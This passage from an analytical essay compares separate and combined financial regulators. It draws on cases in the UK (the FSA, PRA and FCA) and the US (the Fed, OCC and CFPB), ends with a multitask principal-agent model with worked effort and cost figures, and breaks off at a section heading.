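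Ministers and MPs had encouraged this. Turner told the Treasury Committee in February 2009 that politicians had asked the FSA "why are you being so heavy and intrusive", rather than pressing it to look harder at business models, according to Corporate Law and Governance (2009), a legal blog that reported the hearing. A separate prudential regulator would have faced pressure from the same politicians.

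Other evidence in the FSA's review counts against crowding out as the main cause. The FSA devoted many skilled people to prudential work on banks, but most of that effort went into Basel II, a new international agreement on bank capital, and supervisors paid too little attention to whether banks could keep borrowing. In June 2007, for example, the FSA allowed Northern Rock to calculate its capital needs with its own models under the new rules. By this calculation the bank appeared to have surplus capital, and in July it announced a 30 per cent increase in its dividend.

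Insurance is an even better test, because the same agency supervised insurers and protected their customers. Between 2002 and 2004 the FSA overhauled its prudential supervision of insurers, and Turner credited the changes with helping insurers through the crisis. The FSA could learn from the recent failure of Equitable Life, a large life insurer that had closed to new business in 2000. According to Moore, an audit of that case found that departments within the FSA had failed to communicate, so putting them in one agency had not guaranteed that they would share information.

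The FSA was also too gentle with banks on conduct. During the same years, banks sold millions of people payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments after illness or job loss but was often useless to the buyer. They later paid more than £38 billion in compensation. The mis-selling fits the light-touch explanation better than the idea that conduct work absorbed the FSA's energy, because that work should at least have left customers well protected.

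Turner also compared Britain with other countries. A bank the size of Citibank had more than 30 staff from its main American supervisor on site at any time. Even after the FSA's planned reforms, a major British bank would have 10 to 20 people assigned to it, none of them permanently on site. Yet American banks failed, while Canada did well with relatively few supervisors per bank. Spain, which supervised intensively, had also suffered less by early 2009. Turner concluded that success did not correlate with either the structure of regulators or their style of supervision. He compared only a handful of countries, though, and as the FSA's chairman he had some interest in finding that structure was not to blame. The American example suggests that "light touch" is too simple a diagnosis, since a regulator can send many examiners who still look at the wrong risks.

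Light supervision and misplaced attention explain more of Northern Rock's failure than the merger of regulators does. Conduct work probably made matters worse by crowding out prudential supervision, but a separate prudential agency could still have assigned the bank to an insurance team.

### Libor and the opposite problem

The clearest evidence for crowding out comes from conduct regulation during the crisis. Libor was a benchmark interest rate based on what large banks said it would cost them to borrow from one another, and it determined payments on loans and contracts around the world. From 2007, some banks reported lower rates than they expected to pay, to look healthier. The FSA heard about this but for a time did not treat it as possible misconduct.

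The FSA's (2013) response to an internal audit explained that the auditors searched 17 million records and found 97,000 that mentioned Libor or a similar rate. Of these, 74 were relevant to whether banks were understating their rates, and 26 referred directly to understatement. The clearest warnings were two telephone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008. FSA staff were asking what trouble in the Libor market meant for banks' survival, and most did not consider whether anyone was lying.

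The FSA's managers accepted that its focus had been too narrow but defended its priorities. They argued that an agency with both duties was right to put the soundness of large banks first in a crisis. They expected officials in a separate conduct agency to have "both the mandate and the expertise" to pursue the same messages as misconduct. This argument has considerable merit, although the managers had reason to favour the split, since they included the new agencies' designated chief executives. Another cause was that setting Libor was not a regulated activity, and separating the agencies would not by itself have changed that.

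Together, the two episodes fit Schoenmaker and Véron's argument that a merged regulator neglects whichever duty seems less urgent at the time.

### The split of 2013

Parliament's committees did not initially call for the FSA's abolition. In January 2008 the Treasury Committee opposed dismantling the Tripartite arrangements, although it complained that nobody was clearly in charge. It wanted a single authority to handle failing banks, and preferred the Bank of England to the FSA for this role to create "creative tension" between regulators. In the UK Parliament's *Report on banking regulation and supervision* (2009), the committee's chairman, John McFall, said the FSA had "failed spectacularly" but was already moving in the right direction. He wanted it to be confident enough to make decisions that banks and politicians disliked.

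The government changed in 2010, and in June the new finance minister, George Osborne, announced that he would break up the FSA. The *Financial Services Act 2012* renamed the FSA the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and made it the conduct regulator. The FSA's bank and insurance supervisors moved to a new Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) under the Bank of England. The PRA began as a subsidiary of the Bank and became part of it in 2017. A Financial Policy Committee, also at the Bank, took on macroprudential policy.

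The PRA's general objective is to promote the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises: banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and the largest investment firms. The FCA's overall objective is to ensure that markets function well, and its more specific objectives are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of markets and promote competition. A bank therefore has two supervisors. A new bank applies to the PRA for its licence, which the PRA can grant only with the FCA's consent. The division is imperfect because the FCA also oversees the soundness of tens of thousands of smaller firms, such as financial advisers, that the PRA does not supervise.

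Parliament required the FCA and PRA by law to coordinate and to keep a written agreement, their *Memorandum of Understanding*, on how they will do so. Britain had the duty to coordinate from the start, while Australia added it only in 2020.

British law also has a tie-break rule, in section 3I of the Financial Services and Markets Act. Suppose the FCA plans to order a large bank to compensate its customers, and the PRA fears that the payments would make the bank fail. The PRA may stop the FCA if three conditions hold.

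1. The FCA is proposing to use its regulatory or insolvency powers on one or more firms that the PRA supervises.
2. The PRA believes that this may threaten the stability of the British financial system, or bring down a firm in a way that would damage the system.
3. The PRA believes that a direction is necessary to avoid that result.

The PRA can forbid the FCA's action altogether or only the way the FCA intends to carry it out, either for a fixed period or until the PRA revokes the ban. The FCA may refuse only so far as complying would breach Britain's international obligations. The FCA has no matching power to stop the PRA from disadvantaging customers. Britain thus adopted twin peaks without the equality between regulators that Schmulow describes, while the United States gave a council of regulators a veto over its consumer bureau's rules.

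There is no public record of the PRA ever using the power, but outsiders can't be certain that it hasn't, because the Act allows it to withhold a direction from publication on public-interest grounds. The power could also influence the FCA without being used. An FCA official who knows that the PRA can block a measure has good reason to consult it early and soften the proposal.

### London Capital and Finance

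The FCA's worst early failure was at its central task. London Capital and Finance (LCF) sold bonds to ordinary savers and lent out the proceeds. By December 2018 it had raised more than £237 million from 11,625 people, an average of about £20,000 each. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal judge, investigated the FCA's supervision of LCF, and the government published her findings in the *Gloster Report* in December 2020.

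LCF had an FCA licence, but issuing its bonds was not a regulated activity. Savers could easily assume that a regulated company's main product was regulated too. The FCA had inherited LCF in April 2014, when it took over the regulation of tens of thousands of consumer credit firms from another agency. In late 2017 the tax authority approved LCF to manage tax-free savings accounts, and LCF soon began to sell bonds as tax-free products.

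Some callers to the FCA's contact centre alleged fraud or serious irregularity by LCF, and others asked whether it was a scam. The FCA did not respond properly, which Gloster blamed on deficient policies for handling such information. She also found that inadequate training contributed to a case officer's mishandling of LCF's October 2016 application to change its permissions. Senior managers had failed to carry their reforms through to the lower levels of the organisation.

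FCA staff made an unannounced visit to LCF's offices on 10 December 2018, and LCF's directors called in administrators on 30 January 2019. The administrators soon reported "highly suspicious transactions" that had moved large sums to a small group of connected people. In early 2020 they estimated that bondholders might recover as little as 25 per cent of their investment from LCF's assets, a loss of about £178 million.

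Gloster concluded overall that the FCA's supervision of LCF had not enabled the FCA to meet its statutory objectives, a finding reproduced in FX News Group's *FCA under fire for failures of LCF regulation*. She did not decide how much of the loss the FCA had caused, but she found that faster action in late 2018 would have kept more savers' money out of LCF. In its *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, the FCA apologised and accepted all nine of her recommendations to it. The government set up a compensation scheme that paid eligible bondholders 80 per cent of what they had invested, up to £68,000.

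The LCF failure cannot be explained by prudential work drawing attention away from consumer protection, because the FCA had no large banks to keep solvent and no crisis to manage. It failed to connect warnings from the public with a firm on its own register, much as the FSA had failed to use what it knew about Northern Rock. Taylor had argued that the two kinds of regulation need different skills, but Britain did not apply that idea when choosing the FCA's head. Andrew Bailey, who ran the FCA during LCF's last two and a half years, had been the PRA's first chief executive.

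### Compensation for car loans

The largest conflict since the split between compensating customers and keeping lenders stable concerns car loans. Many British car buyers borrow through the dealer, who receives a commission from the lender. Some agreements let the dealer set the interest rate and earn a larger commission when the rate was higher. The FCA banned that type of commission in January 2021 and began to review past loans three years later.

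In October 2024 the Court of Appeal went much further than the FCA had, ruling that dealers owed customers a duty of loyalty when they arranged loans, and that lenders could be liable for commissions to which customers had not given informed consent. Analysts' estimates of the total bill reached as high as £44 billion. Close Brothers, a mid-sized bank with a large car-loan business, had already cancelled its dividend to conserve capital.

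The lenders appealed to the Supreme Court. In January 2025 the Treasury asked to intervene, arguing that the ruling could damage the economy and make car loans harder to get, and that any compensation should be proportionate to customers' losses. The court refused in February. In August it overturned most of the earlier ruling and held that the dealers owed no such duty. It upheld one customer's claim on narrower grounds, because his lender had treated him unfairly by paying the dealer a very large commission that he did not know about.

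Section 3I would have been little use against the original threat, which came from a court, because it allows the PRA to restrain only the FCA. It also covers only firms that the PRA supervises, and the finance arms of car makers, which do much of this lending, are often not British banks. The Treasury had to argue for lenders and the wider economy in public, where the judges could turn it down.

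After the ruling, the FCA designed a compensation scheme for loans made between 2007 and 2024. LBC's *Motor finance compensation scheme set for legal challenge next February* puts the scheme's cost at £9.1 billion, with 12.1 million eligible agreements and an average payment of £829. Lloyds Banking Group, the largest car lender, had set aside £1.95 billion by late 2025, a large sum that it could still absorb.

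The finance businesses of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole are challenging the scheme in the Upper Tribunal, as is the campaign group Consumer Voice. Some challengers claim that it is too generous to consumers and others that it is too generous to lenders, according to Mondaq's *FCA Motor Finance Redress Scheme*. Both sides can therefore contest the FCA's choice before judges, though that doesn't prove the FCA found the right balance.

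The tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026 and will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Motor Finance Update* (2026). In early November the FCA said it would support lenders that made settlement offers in the meantime, provided they offered at least as much as the scheme would pay. Customers who accept cannot claim more later, even if the tribunal's decision would have entitled them to it. If the tribunal strikes down the whole scheme, lenders will have to resolve complaints one by one within the normal deadlines.

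## The United States: a separate consumer bureau, built and cut back

Until July 2011, the same agencies supervised American banks' soundness and most of their treatment of customers, much as the FSA did for British banks. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, supervised the companies that own banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised nationally chartered banks, and other agencies covered the rest. Congress then moved consumer protection to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and left the existing agencies in charge of soundness. Since February 2025, the Trump administration has tried to reduce the bureau to a fraction of its size. No government in the other three countries has wanted to get rid of its conduct regulator.

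### The Fed's mortgage powers

In the early 1990s, some lenders persuaded elderly homeowners who needed a major repair, such as a new roof, to borrow against their houses on terms they did not understand and could not afford. Congress responded in 1994 with the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act. It restricted the most expensive loans, mainly those with an interest rate more than 10 percentage points above the government's borrowing cost or with upfront fees above 8 per cent of the loan. The restrictions covered refinancing and home improvements but not loans to buy a house. Congress expected lenders to invent new practices, so it also told the Fed to prohibit any mortgage practice the Fed found unfair or deceptive, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010).

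The Fed widened the restrictions in December 2001 by lowering the interest-rate limit to 8 points and counting the cost of credit insurance sold for a single upfront premium, the kind of policy that DSB Bank sold in the Netherlands. Lenders largely stopped selling the insurance, but the change otherwise had little effect. Fed economists had expected the restrictions to cover up to 38 per cent of subprime first mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit, but lenders adjusted their terms and only about 1 per cent were covered. The number of covered loans peaked at about 36,000 in 2005, when subprime lending made up about a fifth of new mortgages, according to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024).

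The Fed did not issue another rule under the Act until July 2008. That rule covered nearly all subprime loans and required lenders to verify borrowers' income and check that they could repay. By then the subprime market had shrunk considerably.

The Fed's enforcement had an even larger gap. Many subprime lenders were not banks, though some belonged to the same corporate groups as banks. In January 1998 the Fed's board formally decided not to routinely examine these nonbank subsidiaries for compliance with consumer law, and not to investigate complaints about them. It said this was already the Fed's practice. The Fed fined Citigroup $70 million in 2004 over a subsidiary's subprime lending, but that case grew out of its review of a takeover. The Fed did not end the 1998 policy until September 2009.

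Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman until 2006, later defended this record. He and other officials had feared that new rules would cut off credit to people who had long struggled to get it, and that nobody would enforce the rules against nonbank lenders. They also thought that predatory lenders would get around any list of forbidden practices. The argument about enforcement is weak, since the Fed itself had chosen not to examine some of those lenders. Ben Bernanke, who succeeded Greenspan, had shared many of these doubts but later concluded that the 1994 Act was "probably the best method then available to address unsafe mortgage lending".

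Almost none of these reasons concerned keeping banks solvent. As with Northern Rock, the officials' beliefs about markets seem to be a better explanation than one duty crowding out the other. In this case the two duties even supported the same rule, because banning loans that borrowers could not repay would have protected both borrowers and banks.

### The OCC and the states

Several states wrote stricter laws. North Carolina restricted predatory mortgages in 1999, and in 2002 Georgia made investors who bought abusive loans liable for them. In January 2004 the OCC freed national banks from state laws that interfered with their mortgage lending and barred state officials from inspecting those banks. It also extended the exemption to the banks' mortgage subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court upheld that extension in 2007. The OCC replaced the state laws with its own standard, which forbade banks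 to lend mainly on the value of a house without regard to whether the borrower could repay.

The OCC had a financial interest in the matter because its funding comes from fees on the banks it charters, and a bank that dislikes its regulator can switch charters. McCoy (2009), a law professor, told the Senate that lenders and regulators had become caught in a race to relax lending standards. The OCC's officials replied, correctly, that state-supervised lenders had made most of the subprime loans, but this doesn't explain why national banks needed protection from the states that were trying to restrain lending.

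Competition between regulators is a different problem from the one Taylor described. Congress could have ended that competition by merging the banking agencies into one, without separating consumer protection from soundness.

### The argument over a new agency

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a separate agency for financial products in a 2007 essay, modeled on the federal commission that kept dangerous appliances off the market. She pointed out that Americans could not buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning the house down, but could buy a mortgage with a similar chance of costing them the house. She argued that several federal agencies shared the work of protecting consumers and none had it as its main mission. Lenders could also choose a lenient regulator by choosing their charter.

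The bank regulators mostly opposed her idea when the Obama administration took it up in 2009. John Dugan, who headed the OCC, argued that the two jobs were too closely connected to divide, because an examiner who asks whether borrowers can afford their mortgages is checking both the bank's soundness and its treatment of customers. He also argued that an agency that thought only of consumers might set lending standards without considering their effect on banks. Bernanke asked Congress to leave the work with the Fed, which by then had issued stronger rules on mortgages and credit cards. Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), accepted a new agency to write the rules but wanted bank regulators to keep examining banks for compliance.

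Dugan was right about the overlap, and DSB's failure in the same year was a good example. But his argument would have been stronger if bank regulators, who had both prudential and consumer-protection powers throughout the subprime boom, had used them together to stop bad loans early.

### What Congress built

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created the CFPB, which opened a year later. The bureau writes the rules under federal consumer finance laws for nearly all lenders. It examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, along with mortgage companies and payday lenders of any size. Smaller banks, which make up well over nine in ten, kept their old regulators as examiners, as Bair had wanted for all banks.

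Congress gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It also kept the bureau out of the annual budget process. The director decides how much money is reasonably necessary and requests it from the Fed, which must pay from its "combined earnings" up to a limit. Congress originally set the limit at 12 per cent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The bank regulators don't depend on Congress for money either, and a separate consumer agency that did would have been an obvious target for cuts whenever Congress was hostile to it.

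Dodd-Frank has two procedures for conflicts between the bureau and the prudential agencies. One lets a bank that faces conflicting demands from the bureau and its prudential regulator ask them to resolve the conflict. If they fail, the bank can appeal to a panel with one member from each agency and a third from another bank regulator.

The other procedure lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the heads of the main financial agencies, set aside a CFPB rule that would endanger the banking system or financial stability. This takes two thirds of the council's votes, or seven of ten, and the bureau's director has one. An agency that asks the council to do this must first have tried to resolve its objection with the bureau. Britain's tie-break rule is easier to use, because the PRA can act alone, and broader, because the PRA can also block the FCA's measures against a single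 firm.

The council has never set aside a rule. It came closest in 2017, when the acting head of the OCC questioned whether a rule on arbitration clauses would endanger banks. He decided not to petition the council, and Congress repealed the rule instead, which suggests the veto mattered less than ordinary politics.

The result is only half of twin peaks, because the United States has a conduct regulator for consumer credit and payments but no single prudential regulator. The Fed, the OCC, the FDIC and the states still divide bank supervision by charter. Conduct regulation is also divided, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors and the states regulate insurance. An American who buys an investment policy with life insurance attached may get no help from the CFPB.

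### What the bureau achieved

By its own count, the bureau took 321 public enforcement actions from 2012 to 2022, which led to about $16 billion in relief for consumers and $3.7 billion in penalties. The relief includes cancelled debts as well as cash, and some of those debts would never have been repaid. Most of the relief, $10.4 billion, came in the first four years, and the Philadelphia Fed's *When Regulatory Oversight Tightens, Do Mortgages Become Scarcer for Riskier Borrowers?* puts the total by 2019 at just over $12 billion.

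The bureau's best-known case concerned Wells Fargo, one of the country's largest banks. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. In September 2016 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, the OCC fined it $35 million and Los Angeles collected another $50 million. The case is poor evidence that a specialised agency finds misconduct early, because the *Los Angeles Times* had described the sales pressure in December 2013 and the city had sued in May 2015. But the OCC had done worse, since its own 2017 review found that examiners had known of 700 whistle-blower complaints by early 2010 and had failed to follow them up.

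Wells Fargo's heaviest sanction came from a prudential regulator, the Fed, which in February 2018 barred the bank from growing until it improved its management. The limit stayed in place for more than seven years. The CFPB had no comparable power, but in December 2022 it ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion, including more than $2 billion to customers, for mishandling car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts.

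Fuster, Plosser and Vickery (2018), in *Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?*, used the $10 billion threshold to test whether the bureau changed how banks behaved, which enforcement totals can't show. Among banks with assets between $1 billion and $25 billion, they compared the 48 that came under CFPB supervision in July 2011 with the 532 that did not. They tracked each group's share of new mortgages from 2010 to 2013, adjusting for differences in location, loan and borrower. If the supervised banks' share fell only after the bureau opened, supervision was a likely cause.

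Total lending hardly changed, but the supervised banks made fewer mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, whose borrowers tend to have lower incomes and are often buying a first home. They lent more to affluent buyers of expensive houses. The supervised banks' share of the insured loans in the sample fell by 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points, from about 44 per cent. That implies they cut this lending by roughly 10 to 17 per cent, depending on how much of the business the exempt banks picked up.

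People who already had insured loans fared better. Among borrowers 60 days behind on their payments, customers of supervised banks were 16 per cent more likely to avoid falling 90 days behind. Fuster and his colleagues found no such difference in how many people fell behind in the first place, so the supervised banks had probably started to treat struggling borrowers more carefully, for example by contacting them sooner.

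The evidence that supervision caused these changes is good. Some other rules also begin at $10 billion, but lending to small businesses, which the bureau did not oversee, showed no similar pattern. Part of the retreat from insured loans also reversed after the 2016 election, when banks expected the bureau to be more lenient. However, the study covers mid-sized banks, so the largest banks may have reacted differently. It also leaves out the effects of the bureau's rules, which apply to lenders of every size.

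### The critics

Fuster and colleagues give some support to the most common complaint, that the bureau makes credit harder to get. In a 2012 report, two House Republicans warned that the bureau would cut off lending to large parts of the population (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Oversight Report Predicts CFPB Will Severely Constrain Credit*, 2012). The loss of mortgage lending was less drastic, but it fell on the riskier borrowers whom the bureau was supposed to help. Whether they were better off without the loans depends on how many would have defaulted, which Fuster and colleagues don't establish.

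Business groups also objected to how the bureau worked. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the bureau sent enforcement lawyers on routine examinations, which made banks treat every question as the start of a lawsuit. Others accused it of regulation by enforcement, or punishing one firm to show the rest what it wanted instead of writing a rule first. When it settled its first enforcement action, against the credit card lender Capital One, it published guidance on card marketing for the whole industry the same day.

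The objection about accountability was more fundamental. The bureau had a single director whom the president could not easily dismiss, and Congress could not threaten its budget. The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were also independent, but each had several commissioners, from both parties, who could challenge one another. Republicans proposed a commission and an annual budget from Congress. The bureau's supporters suspected that Republicans wanted to weaken it. Many of them did, but the objection holds whatever their motives, because a director with that much freedom can also choose to do very little.

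### The cutback

The bureau had already been through a milder cutback, which required no new law. After Mick Mulvaney, a long-standing critic, took over in November 2017, public enforcement actions fell from 0.72 a week to 0.20. Payments to consumers fell from $43 million a week to $6.4 million, and then to $0.9 million early in his successor's term. Staff fell by 15 per cent in less than two years.

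The second cutback went much further. President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head a week later. He stopped examinations, closed the headquarters and told employees not to work without permission. He also told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it already held more than $700 million.

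The employees' union sued, and in March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction against mass dismissals. An appeals court loosened it in April, and within days officials sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees. Jackson blocked those dismissals too. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but the full court set aside that ruling in December.

In March 2026 Vought tried again, with a plan to cut staff from 1,174 to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). On 19 June the appeals court refused to let him start and returned the case to Jackson. Cai (2026), in *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, describes the same plan as a cut of about two thirds, which fits if the comparison is with early 2025 staffing. On 10 July Jackson paused the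 case at both sides' request so that Brian Johnson, the nominee for director, could review the plan if the Senate confirmed him. The injunction remains in force during the pause. If there is no director by 3 January 2027, the parties must tell the court the next day whether the pause should continue, according to the National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026).

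The administration has also targeted the bureau's funding. In July 2025 Congress cut the limit on the Fed's payments from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the 2009 figure, or from about $823 million to about $446 million a year. Senate Republicans had first proposed a limit of zero, but the Senate's rules for budget bills did not allow it.

That November the Justice Department made a more radical argument, that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Fed had been losing money since 2022, because it paid banks more interest on their deposits than it earned on its bonds, so by that definition it had nothing to give the bureau. Jackson rejected the argument in December, and Vought asked the Fed for money again in January. On 13 March 2026 a federal court in California also rejected the argument, in a suit by community groups including the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, and ordered the bureau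 to keep requesting the money it needs for its legal duties (NCRC's *A Win for Consumers* (2026)).

The bureau's finance chief has since weakened the cost argument for dismissing staff. He told the court that the bureau could operate indefinitely at its present size under the lower limit, provided its costs grew no faster than wages in general.

The courts have had much less effect on the bureau's work. In April 2025 its leaders told staff to halve the number of examinations. The leaders also dropped many of the cases they had inherited, including one that accused Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest, and no judge can make an agency bring a particular lawsuit. New York's attorney general sued Capital One over the same accounts in May 2025, but her office can act only for New Yorkers, and most states have fewer lawyers available for such cases.

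### Easier to remove, or harder to remove quietly

The prudential agencies also shrank under the same president over the same months. In April 2025 the FDIC planned to cut about a fifth of its staff. That autumn the Fed's head of supervision announced that her department in Washington would shrink by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Both agencies also relaxed some of their rules. But nobody ordered bank examiners to stop work or proposed to operate without a deposit insurer.

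This supports the view that separation made the consumer function easier to remove. Vought could stop examinations, cases and rule-writing with a few emails because they were all in one agency with one head. If they had been spread across the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC, he would have had to go through three sets of managers who were also responsible for keeping banks solvent.

Separation isn't the only difference. Banks need regulators that can license them and insure their deposits, so they lobby against abolishing those agencies even if they dislike the rules, but few banks would miss the CFPB. A consumer division inside the Fed would have been just as unpopular with banks, and the chairman could have wound it down to please them or the president without announcing it.

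In 1998 the Fed quietly decided not to investigate a whole category of complaints, and it kept that policy for more than eleven years, until a financial crisis forced a change. The CFPB's stop-work order, by contrast, was in court within days. Employees and community groups had an identifiable agency to sue over. Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to do specific things, such as answer complaints and run particular offices, so judges could compare the orders with the statute.

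Vought wanted to remove up to 90 per cent of the bureau's employees. By March 2026 it had lost about 30 per cent, mostly through resignations, which is close to the cut the Fed planned for its own supervisors in Washington. More staff may leave, because in May 2026 the bureau told all of them to move to Washington, even though the administration had ended the lease on the bureau's headquarters there six years early.

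On this evidence, separation helped keep the CFPB in existence but did little to keep it working, so it was of little use to people whose banks cheated them in 2025. A later government would still benefit, because it would inherit trained staff, a legal mandate and a source of funding instead of having to persuade Congress to start again.

The bureau's funding had a similar weakness. Congress designed it to withstand later Congresses hostile to the bureau, and the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in 2024. But the bureau receives money only when its director requests it, so a director who wants the bureau to fail can stop making requests.

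### The Supreme Court and independent regulators

Chopra had no legal protection from dismissal because the Supreme Court had removed it in *Seila Law v. CFPB* in June 2020. The court ruled five to four that Congress could not give such protection to the sole head of an agency with so much executive power, but it left the rest of the bureau intact. Joe Biden was the first president to benefit, and he replaced the Republican director on the day he took office in January 2021.

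*Seila Law* still left room for a commission. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the court had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from removal without cause, and dozens of agencies have relied on that precedent since. The commission that critics wanted instead of a single director could therefore have been legally independent.

The Supreme Court closed off that option in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners because their service was inconsistent with his priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Six justices held that the president must be able to remove at will any official who exercises his power, and they overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent. They reasoned that voters can hold a president responsible for the government only if he controls the people who run it. The three dissenters argued that Congress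 had long created agencies of this kind and that nothing in the Constitution forbade it.

A commission can still slow a president down, since he needs people to fill the seats and the Senate must confirm them, but its members no longer have job security. The same would be true of a new federal AI regulator, whether Congress gave it one goal or two.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court ruled five to four that the president may dismiss the Fed's governors only for cause, after giving them notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on the history of America's first national banks, which politicians were not supposed to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the ruling the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between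 the two decisions.

The court's reasons concerned monetary policy, but the same governors also supervise banks. An executive order of February 2025 treated the two roles differently, putting the Fed's supervision, but not its monetary policy, under White House review. Even so, prudential regulation at the Fed now has more formal protection than consumer protection has at the CFPB. Congress could give consumer protection the same security by returning it to the Fed. However, the Fed's governors had that security throughout the years when they left most of their 1994 powers unused.

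## Does separation work? The economic argument and the cross-country studies

Fed officials had job security but still did not use the Fed's mortgage powers, and the FSA and APRA each neglected part of their work too. One explanation from economists is that officials have limited time and are rewarded more for one duty than for the other, which can lead to neglect even when nobody is lazy or captured by industry.

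### One agency with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses schoolteachers to illustrate the problem. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores in basic skills, the teachers will spend more time on those skills and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which standard tests don't measure well. A reward for one task works much like a penalty on the other. The main assumption is that how burdensome a person finds the work depends only on her total effort, not on how she divides it between tasks.

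The same reasoning applies to a regulator with two duties. Call its effort on the soundness of banks e1 and its effort on their treatment of customers e2. Each unit of effort earns officials a reward, b1 for soundness and b2 for conduct. The rewards are seldom cash, and more often larger budgets, promotions, praise from ministers or the absence of bad headlines. Without the original model's terms for risk, the agency chooses e1 and e2 to maximise

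b1·e1 + b2·e2 − C(e1 + e2)

where C is the cost of the total effort, which rises faster and faster as the staff become stretched.

Suppose that total effort E costs officials E²/2, and that each unit of effort earns them 6 on soundness or 4 on conduct. Moving a unit from conduct to soundness gains them 2 and leaves the cost unchanged, so they move all of it. They then add effort on soundness until the next unit would cost as much as it earns. That unit costs about E, so they stop at 6. The agency puts 6 units of effort into soundness, at a total cost of 18, and none into conduct, even though conduct work is also rewarded.

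Suppose instead that each task goes to a separate agency with its own staff and cost function. The prudential agency still chooses 6. The conduct agency has no other task, so it continues until the next unit costs 4, and chooses 4. Customers now get protection and banks get as much supervision as before, but the total cost rises from 18 to 26.

Part of that gain comes from the second agency's extra set of staff. A fairer comparison gives the single agency two sets of staff as well. If it splits the work evenly between them, a total effort of E costs only E²/4.

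| Arrangement | Effort on soundness | Effort on conduct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, one set of staff | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Two agencies, one set of staff each | 6 | 4 | 26 |
| One agency, two sets of staff | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| One agency, two sets of staff, total effort limited to 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Two agencies, total effort limited to 6, divided by the legislature | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Doubling a single agency's staff doubles the supervision of banks but still gives customers nothing. The last two rows show the effect of separation when the legislature will pay for only 6 units of effort. Two agencies cost nearly the same as one, but they let the legislature decide how to divide the effort. Customers gain 2 units and bank supervision loses 2, which is an improvement only if the legislature values the gain more than the loss.

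A legislature could try to set how a single agency divides its resources by reserving part of the budget for conduct regulation. That works only if someone outside the agency can check that the conduct staff are doing conduct work. In a crisis, the head of a merged agency can quietly reassign them to work on failing banks, whereas the head of a separate prudential agency would have to ask the conduct agency for staff.

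Holmstrom and Milgrom also described a remedy that needs no reorganisation, which is to weaken the reward for the more visible task. Their example is a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful. If careful work matters enough, she should pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time. The builder then has no reason to favour either task and will divide his effort as she asks. Most legislatures already do this by paying regulators fixed salaries, but they can't stop newspapers from giving a bank failure more space than a misleading fee.

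### When the tasks help each other

The all-or-nothing result depends on assuming that the two tasks compete for time and don't help each other. John Dugan assumed roughly the opposite when he argued against creating the CFPB.

His argument fits the same model if work on either task makes the other easier, so that the cost function becomes e1²/2 + e2²/2 − e1·e2/2. With the same rewards, a single agency now chooses about 10.7 units of work on soundness and 9.3 on conduct, while two agencies that shared nothing would still choose 6 and 4. Much of the disagreement over twin peaks is therefore about how often the same piece of work serves both goals. An affordability check clearly does, but an insider-dealing investigation or a calculation of insurance reserves mostly doesn't.

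The two tasks have to overlap in the work itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom found no comparable effect when the results of the tasks reinforce each other. Fair lending may well keep banks sound, as Schmulow's point about American mortgages suggests, but that alone won't lead a busy supervisor to spend time on fair lending.

They also worked out how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. The best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards. Because the workers are identical, this argument for separation doesn't rely on Taylor's claim that the two kinds of regulation need different skills.

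However, twin peaks divides tasks by goal, so each agency has some tasks that are easy to measure and others that are hard. A prudential regulator can measure a bank's capital fairly easily, but not its managers' judgement. A conduct regulator can count the fines it imposes but not the mis-selling it prevents. An agency with a single goal can still neglect work that isn't measured, as the FCA did with callers' warnings about London Capital and Finance.

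In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, two workers should never share responsibility for a task, because sharing exposes both workers' pay to the same luck and the employer must compensate both for the risk. This hardly applies to officials on fixed salaries, so it gives little reason to reject Hayne's plan to let ASIC and APRA enforce the same duties on superannuation trustees. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warned that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks.

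### Clear missions

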